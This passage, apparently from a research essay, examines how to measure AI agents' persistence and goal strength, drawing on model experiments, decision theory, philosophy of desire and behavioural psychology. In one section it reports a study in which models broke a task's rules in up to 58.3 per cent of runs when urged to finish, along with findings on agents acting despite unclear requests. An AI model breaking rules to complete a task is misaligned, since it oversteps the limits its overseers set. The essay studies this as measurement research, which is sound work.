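Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it hardly ever switched. It never changed animals in 30 of its 40 runs, and changed only once in each of the other 10. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people did, while Gemini and Qwen were not significantly different from people. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily. It also often failed to name a valid option and had to try again, so some of its switching may have been erratic rather than a sign of low persistence.

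Every full net earned one point, so these differences are unlikely to come from how much the players valued a net. They don't follow general ability either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the strongest models of 2025, but they fall on opposite sides of the human average. The models come from different developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of capability. Even so, a tester who knew only that a model was stronger than Qwen could not have predicted whether it would persist more or less.

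### Telling agents to continue or to quit

Persistence can also change when capability doesn't. Lee and colleagues gave models a job that the rules made impossible to finish. The same models broke the rules in 29.2 per cent of runs, rising to 58.3 per cent when prompts to finish the job were added. In the simple model of quitting, the prompts may have raised the value of finishing or reduced the weight the agents gave to the rules, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

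Developers can also train models to be more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work on its own for long periods often kept trying when it met obstacles that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. Successive models usually differ in both training and ability, so comparing them can't establish which one caused the difference in persistence.

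Prompts can also make agents quit more often. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request left out something important. In one example, an agent has to give a delivery driver access to a building but can't be sure which person the user means. The researchers compared ordinary instructions with two alternatives. One told agents they could quit at any time, and the other told them they must quit if they lacked information or couldn't rule out harm.

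Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" unless someone tells them clearly when to stop. But an agent with only permission to quit still has the user's request to carry out, so it may have continued because it was following instructions.

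Several of the models come from the same families, which makes it possible to compare weaker and stronger relatives under the stricter instruction.

| Family | Share of tasks on which each model quit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0%; 70B: 8% |
| Qwen 3 | 8B: 35%; 32B: 6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.7: 48%; 4: 72% |
| GPT | 4o mini: 28%; 4o: 58%; 5: 12% |

The larger or newer model quit more often in the Llama and Claude families and less often in the Qwen family. Among the GPT models, the quitting rate doubled from the first model to the second, then fell below its original level in GPT-5. A forecast for GPT-5 based on the two earlier models would have been badly wrong.

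GPT-5 may have had less need to quit, since it had the highest safety score of any model under the ordinary instructions. The smallest Llama model never quit and didn't become safer, so it may have failed to follow the instruction or to recognize the risks. A low quitting rate can therefore result from either high or low capability.

### What a forecast would need

If a tester knows how reliable an agent is, even a weak agent's quitting point can be informative. Suppose the agent with 90 per cent reliability accepts a detour of 11 steps and refuses one of 12. An agent should accept *n* steps at reliability *r* if

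*V*/κ > *n*/*r*^*n*

where *V* is the value of the goal and κ the cost of each step. Accepting 11 steps means that *V*/κ is more than 35, and refusing 12 means that it is at most about 42. (The true figure is 10/0.25 = 40.) With the same *V*/κ, an agent with 99 per cent reliability should accept between 26 and 31 steps, and the correct answer is 29. A tester who had recorded only that the first agent quit after 11 steps could not have made this prediction.

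The calculation assumes that the stronger agent has the same *V*/κ as the weaker one, but training can easily change that ratio. To check, the tester needs to measure persistence at several levels of capability, ideally in models with similar training. If *V*/κ stays about the same across four models of increasing ability, the tester can reasonably expect the same of a fifth. If it rises or falls steadily, the tester can extend the trend with less confidence. If it varies irregularly, as the GPT quitting rates do, the tester has no basis for a forecast. Everitt and colleagues found that models rank in much the same order on different tasks, but this can't replace these measurements because it concerns one set of models at a single time.

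At each level, the tester should record the agent's actual chance of success and the chance it believes it has. The tester could find the actual chance, even on tasks the agent normally abandons, by letting some copies quit and requiring others to continue. Asking the agent for an estimate before each attempt would give some idea of the believed chance, although the agent may not base its decision on the estimate it reports. The tester should also record the exact instructions, the tokens, time and money each attempt uses, any penalty for failing, and what else the agent could have done.

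Comparing different models always mixes the effects of capability and training to some extent. A tester could avoid this by making a single model less reliable, for example by having a fixed share of its actions fail at random and telling it the failure rate. If the longest detour the model will accept shrinks about as much as the formula predicts when the failure rate rises, its decision to quit depends on its chance of success. If it quits at the same point whatever the failure rate, making it more reliable probably won't make it more persistent.

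## Is goal strength a quantity apart from costs and the scale of utility?

If a tester knows how reliable an agent is, they can work out *V*/κ, the value of the agent's goal measured in units of work, from the point at which it quits. A better test probably couldn't measure *V* alone. Philosophers have argued that no behaviour reveals a single desire in isolation, and in decision theory the size of *V* depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

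### Belief and desire together

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. In his example, a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps a coat handy and plants out more seedlings. In 1957 Peter Geach objected that this describes only a gardener who wants the garden to do well. A gardener who wanted to ruin it could expect the same rain and do none of these things.

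The philosopher U. T. Place, in an essay on Ryle's behaviourism, quotes Geach's other example. Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. In that case he was acting on his belief that it would rain, though an onlooker who didn't know about the penance would probably have thought he expected dry weather. Place adds that we also can't predict what people will do from what they want unless we know how they think they can get it.

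Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, also published in 1957, reached a similar conclusion by trying to define expectation without mentioning the mind. On the definition he considered, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. If he meets her but takes her for a stranger, nothing is fulfilled, so the definition has to mention what he takes her to be. If he thinks he is at the bus terminal, meeting her may surprise him, so it has to mention where he thinks he is. If he wants something else more than to find her, he may not react either way, so it has to mention his desires. Each addition brings back a term the definition was supposed to replace. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectations of infants and animals might escape the problem.

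Defining wanting as continuing to try raises the same difficulty, because the definition must also require that the agent believes trying will help and wants nothing else more.

Place thought that desires could still be dispositions, and compared them to voltage. By Ohm's law, the current in a wire is the voltage divided by the resistance, so nobody can predict the current from the voltage alone, but nobody concludes from this that voltage is unreal. This is a good reply, and the simple model of quitting has much the same form as Ohm's law. But an electrician can compare the voltages of two batteries by connecting each to the same resistor. A tester can similarly compare two rewards using the same rat, but can't compare two rats this way, because the tester can't give the second rat the first rat's cost of pressing a lever.

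### A scale with no natural zero or unit

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn preferences into numbers, which economists call *utilities*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains, enough facts about which things an agent prefers to which can determine how much it prefers them. The method relies on gambles. Suppose a hen prefers a nest to litter, and litter to nothing. We offer her either litter for certain or a gamble that gives her a nest with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. If she is indifferent when *q* is 0.6, then

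*u*(litter) = 0.6 × *u*(nest) + 0.4 × *u*(nothing)

Both of the scales below satisfy this equation and predict the same choices.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Litter | 6 | 130 |
| Nest | 10 | 150 |

The nest's number is 67 per cent higher than the litter's on one scale and 15 per cent higher on the other, so that comparison is meaningless. But on both scales, the gain from nothing to litter is 60 per cent of the gain from nothing to a nest. Temperature works the same way. It makes no sense to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, but a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 15°C, even when converted to Fahrenheit.

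In the simple model, *V* is already a difference, the gain from reaching the goal instead of missing it, and κ is the loss from one more unit of work. The arbitrary zero therefore does no harm. The arbitrary unit does. If we double every utility, the quitting point becomes

*n\** = *p*(2*V*) / (2κ) = *pV* / κ

which is the same as before. Agent A, who values the goal at 10 and pays 1 per unit of work, quits after 9 units. An agent with a value of 20 and a cost of 2 also quits after 9. If all their other utilities differ by the same factor, these agents have the same preferences, written in different units.

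A and D supposedly both valued the goal at 10, while each unit of work cost D three times as much. If we divide D's numbers by three, D values the goal at 3.3 and work costs D the same as it costs A. Their choices between this goal and work can't show which description is right. It is natural to say that work costs D more if D does a third as much work as A for every goal, and that D values this goal less if D quits early only for this goal. Both statements compare D's goals and costs with one another, so neither needs a unit that A and D share.

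The dispute about dopamine has the same structure. In the worked example with the lever and free chow, doubling the cost of a press led to the same choices as halving the value of all food, because the two sets of numbers differ only in their unit. The two theories make different predictions only if the rat must also trade food against something else, such as a mild shock. A rat that values food half as much should tolerate only a weaker shock for a pellet, while one that only finds pressing harder should tolerate as strong a shock as before.

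A tester could create a common unit by scoring every agent's best outcome 1 and its worst 0. Economists sometimes do this, but it makes a goal's score depend on the agent's other outcomes. If the goal is A's best outcome, it scores 1. If A then discovers something ten times better, the goal's score drops to 0.1, even though A would work as hard for the goal as before. Utilities based on gambles also reflect an agent's attitude to risk. A hen that dislikes gambling will require a higher *q* before giving up her litter, so litter will score higher even if she likes it no more than other hens do.

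### Strong preferences and steady choices

The simple model assumes that an agent always picks the better option. Real agents vary, so researchers often use a model in which the chance of continuing is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more the agent values continuing than stopping, and β, the rationality parameter, is how reliably it picks the better option. Only their product appears in the formula. If an agent faces this choice repeatedly with the same Δ, it will continue e^(βΔ) times on average before it stops.

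| Preference for continuing, Δ | Rationality, β | Chance of continuing each time | Average number of times it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1/3 | 42% | 0.7 |

An agent with a strong preference and noisy choices can behave just like one with a preference a third as strong and less noisy choices. Noise shortens persistence when continuing is the better option and lengthens it when stopping is better, so a tester can't correct for it by always adjusting measured persistence in the same direction.

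Comparing an agent with itself helps here too. The log odds of continuing, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), equal βΔ. If an animal continues 73 per cent of the time for one reward and 88 per cent of the time for another, the log odds are about 1 and 2, so its preference for continuing is about twice as strong with the second reward, provided β is the same in both tests. A distracting room could change β, and so could haloperidol, which appears to make people choose more randomly.

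### What if the agent is irrational?

Agents also make systematic mistakes. The rats with a reset lever, for example, nearly always reset too late. A researcher whose model allows only random errors would probably have to attribute this to the rats liking to press or disliking the reset lever.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about its mistakes. They divide the agent into a *reward function*, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all its biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the agent wants. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would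 do in every situation, so further tests can't solve the problem.

Take a rat that presses a lever 20 times and stops. Among the explanations that fit are these:

- The rat wants nothing, and its planner always produces 20 presses.
- At every moment, the rat wants to do whatever it is about to do, and it succeeds perfectly.
- At every moment, the rat wants to do anything except what it is about to do, and it always picks the worst action for itself.

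Scientists usually reject absurd explanations like these in favour of simpler ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that all three kinds are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. A believable account of a person has to add details about their biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If we reverse both the wants and the planner in a believable account, the result is about as simple and fits the same behaviour.

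The argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they don't fully explain what makes a language reasonable. Second, they only conjecture that believable explanations are complex. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if they are wrong about complexity, because we can't use simplicity to choose between two equally simple explanations.

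They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which behaviour alone can't supply. Testers make these all the time when they assume that hungry rats want food and usually act in their own interest. Such assumptions are well supported by biology, since an animal that always chose what was worst for it would soon die. They are enough to rule out the absurd explanations of the rat's 20 presses, but they don't determine how much the rat wants the food.

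Other researchers have made progress by assuming more. Some have inferred particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with a person's preferences. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that if an observer knows how randomly an agent chooses, watching it pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function, apart from an arbitrary added constant. If the observer doesn't know the amount of randomness, the unit of reward is arbitrary again, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the agent's choices the same in every environment.

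Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. Rescaling is unproblematic for a machine that has to serve one person's preferences, but not for a tester who wants to know which of two agents has the stronger goal.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

One measure of goal-directedness doesn't depend on the unit of utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves the prediction.

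In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can tell where the cheese is, and it moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. According to the choice model, it should move towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)).
2. Find the β that best predicts the mouse. This is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of 80 per cent.
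3. Average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

If a mouse always moves towards the cheese, a model with infinite β assigns probability 1 to every move it makes. The average logarithm of these probabilities is 0, so the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

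If the utilities are 2 and −2 instead, the best β falls to half of ln 2, and the predictions and the score of 0.19 stay the same. This works because the second step chooses the best β. If a tester fixed β at 1, the average logarithm for the mouse that always succeeds would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the tester had changed the unit.

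Removing the unit also removes any information about how much the cheese matters. A starving mouse and a well-fed one that slightly prefers cheese to nothing could both move towards it every time, because going one way costs no more than going the other. Both would score 0.69. A tester could add a cost of movement to the utility function and look for the *V* and κ that best predict the mouse's movements, but for a known chance of success this would yield the ratio *V*/κ again.

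The score can also fail to distinguish poor information from poor motivation. One mouse might have a nose that is right only 80 per cent of the time but always follow it, while another has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. If the tester treats their moves as responses to the true position of the cheese, both score 0.19. If the tester treats them as responses to what each mouse smelled, the first mouse's score rises to 0.69 and the second's stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the tester includes.

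They also calculated scores for a simulated agent crossing a windy grid next to a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of an agent that always acted optimally fell. More kinds of behaviour reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This creates a dilemma for testers, because differences in capability matter least on easy tasks, but success on those tasks is also weaker evidence of a goal.

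Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives a score of 0 to a mouse that can't affect whether it gets the cheese, however badly it wants it. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean that the goal is missing. MEG is therefore best read as a measure of how much evidence some behaviour provides for a goal, not of how much the goal matters to the agent. That evidence can be overwhelming even when the goal hardly matters.

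### What else could strength be?

Goal strength could be real even though its unit is arbitrary. Length has no natural unit either, but we can compare two tables by measuring both with the same ruler. A realist about goal strength has to find a similar common standard for comparing the strength of goals.

The most modest proposal is that strength is a ranking among an agent's own goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically call one desire stronger than another if the agent would act on the first when it could satisfy only one and all else was equal. Such a ranking doesn't depend on the unit of utility, and we can use it to compare a mink's desire for its pool with its desire for food. We can't use it to tell whether one mink wants to swim more than another does.

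Holding all else equal is hard even within one agent. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants a child to do well. This person may be readier to help the child when cheerful and wide awake than when sad and sleepy, though they care just as much. A tester who ranked that desire against another might get a different order on a sleepy day than on a wakeful one, for instance if helping the child took more effort than satisfying the other desire.

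Another proposal is that strong desires are the ones that feel intense. Federico Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, accepts that this is partly true but gives several reasons why it can't be the whole truth. A parent may want to see their daughter again more than almost anything else, but feel very little while they are sure that they will. If something put the reunion in doubt, the feeling could become overwhelming. But in an experiment with smokers, people reported stronger cravings when they believed they would soon be able to smoke. A tester who relied on feelings would still have to correct for beliefs, without knowing in advance whether those beliefs had strengthened or weakened the feeling.

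Comparing feelings between people is also difficult, animals can't report theirs, and language models' reports of their own motivation only weakly predict what they do.

A third view treats strength as a causal power. According to Burdman, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that a desire is strong to the extent that it helps produce an attempt to satisfy it. This allows for strong desires that never lead to action, because a competing desire may win or an injury may prevent the attempt. In Mele's example, lightning leaves a man permanently unable to try to do anything, but there is still a fact about which of his desires was stronger at the time. The view can therefore account for false negatives in persistence tests, where an agent has a strong goal but doesn't persist. But the point at which an agent quits depends on every desire, belief and cost that affects it at that moment, so calling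 strength a cause doesn't tell a tester how to isolate it.

Neuroscience might supply such a quantity. Timothy Schroeder has argued that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards change behaviour. A desire's strength is then the amount of such learning that its apparent satisfaction would cause. This amount can stay constant while mood and tiredness change what the agent does, which fits the example of Cecilia. Surprisingly, the theory also implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as it represented them and learned in the right way. Burdman objects that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire, and thinks that the capacity to drive learning is only one of several aspects of strength.

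A brain signal can be measured in physical units, such as a neuron's firings per second, so it would be a good way to compare one animal's responses to different rewards. To compare two animals, a tester would also need to know that the same signal has the same effect in both brains, and the obvious way to check is to look at their behaviour. The problem is clearest in artificial agents. If developers doubled every reward in an agent's training, its internal estimates of value should roughly double, while the best action in each situation stayed the same. A researcher can read these estimates directly, but their scale depends on the rewards the developers chose.

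Burdman thinks desires have several kinds of strength, none more fundamental than the rest. They include feeling, valuing, motivation, persistence and *recurrence*, which is how often a desire returns. A teenager who thinks about an electric guitar several times a day has a desire with high recurrence. So does someone who can't stop thinking about a distant war and wants it to end, but does nothing because they believe they can't help. People with an addiction can typically resist each craving as it comes, but the cravings keep returning for years.

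Persistence in this sense is a property of the desire, but obstacle tests measure how long behaviour persists. Professional athletes go on wanting to win through years of strict diets and training, and someone who stopped training because of an injury might want to win just as much. A cat that gives up on an empty mousehole may still want mice for the rest of its life. A tester could come closer to measuring Burdman's kind of persistence by checking whether an agent returns to a goal once the obstacle is gone.

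### The dispute over response strength

Behaviour analysts, who study how behaviour depends on the environment, have argued for more than 80 years about a similar quantity, *response strength*. They traditionally say that a reward strengthens the response that produced it, and many treat a response's rate, speed, force and persistence as signs of its strength.

De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, point out that this term can mean two things. It may be a convenient summary of the measurements, in which case it can't explain why an animal persists, because persistence is part of what it summarizes. Or it may refer to a hidden property that causes everything measured, in which case researchers need evidence for it other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, or the explanation is circular. De Haan and Simon think the concept is unnecessary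 and would explain changes in behaviour by a process of selection similar to evolution.

The behaviour analyst B. F. Skinner similarly argued that his field should study the probability of a response and that talk of strength added nothing useful. Peter Killeen and Hall disagreed. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a hidden variable behind measurements that rise and fall together, and concluded that the various measures of responding reflect a single underlying strength. But in their model the overall response rate matched this hidden variable perfectly, so, as de Haan and Simon note, researchers could use the rate and ignore the hidden variable.

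The correlations Killeen and Hall found are still useful for predicting one measure from another, but they don't show what the measures have in common. Hunger could make a rat press sooner, faster and for longer, but so could anything else that made it more active.

David Palmer has defended the concept of response strength for cases where response rates don't help. People recognize a word faster if they have just seen a related one, so something about the response must have changed before they made it. Palmer suggests that many possible responses compete at any moment and that only the strongest occurs. This is close to what a realist about goals needs, because it allows a tendency to exist while a stronger one hides it. But it doesn't provide a scale for measuring the hidden tendencies.

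John Nevin's work offers one such quantity, resistance to change. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, which Nevin wrote with Randolph Grace, compares behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its speed and resistance to change as its mass. Researchers measure resistance by disrupting an animal's behaviour and seeing what proportion of its earlier rate remains. Suppose a pigeon pecks 80 times a minute under a red light and 40 times under a green one, and extra food lowers these rates to 40 and 30. The pigeon still pecks faster under the red light, but its behaviour under the green light is more resistant to change, because it keeps 75 per cent of its original rate there, compared with 50 per cent under the red light.

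Using proportions improves on the breakpoint because an animal that always pecks slowly doesn't score lower for it. Nevin and Grace also hoped to unify the strength of learning with the value of incentives. If they were right, resistance to change would be a good candidate measure of goal strength.

Evidence on reward size gives little support for using resistance to change as a measure of goal strength. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which larger rewards sometimes made behaviour more resistant and sometimes had effects that seemed to depend on context. In two new experiments with people, larger rewards changed neither the rate of responding nor its resistance to change. People should usually value a larger reward more, so a measure of goal strength ought to detect the difference. The participants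 may not have cared much about the extra reward, but supporting that explanation would require another measure of how much they cared.

Resistance to change also depends on rewards that the behaviour didn't earn. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes Nevin's theory, in which the rate of a response depends on how closely rewards follow from it, while its resistance to change depends on all the rewards available in that setting. Free rewards should therefore make a response less frequent but more persistent. Clinicians have seen this pattern when they reward a patient for an alternative to a problem behaviour. The problem behaviour becomes less frequent, but what remains of it is harder to disrupt.

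Some researchers now doubt parts of the theory, including its account of why free rewards have this effect. But if the rate of a response can fall while its resistance to change rises, the two can't both measure a single strength. A tester who trusted resistance to change might conclude that giving a pigeon free grain had increased its desire for the grain it pecks for.
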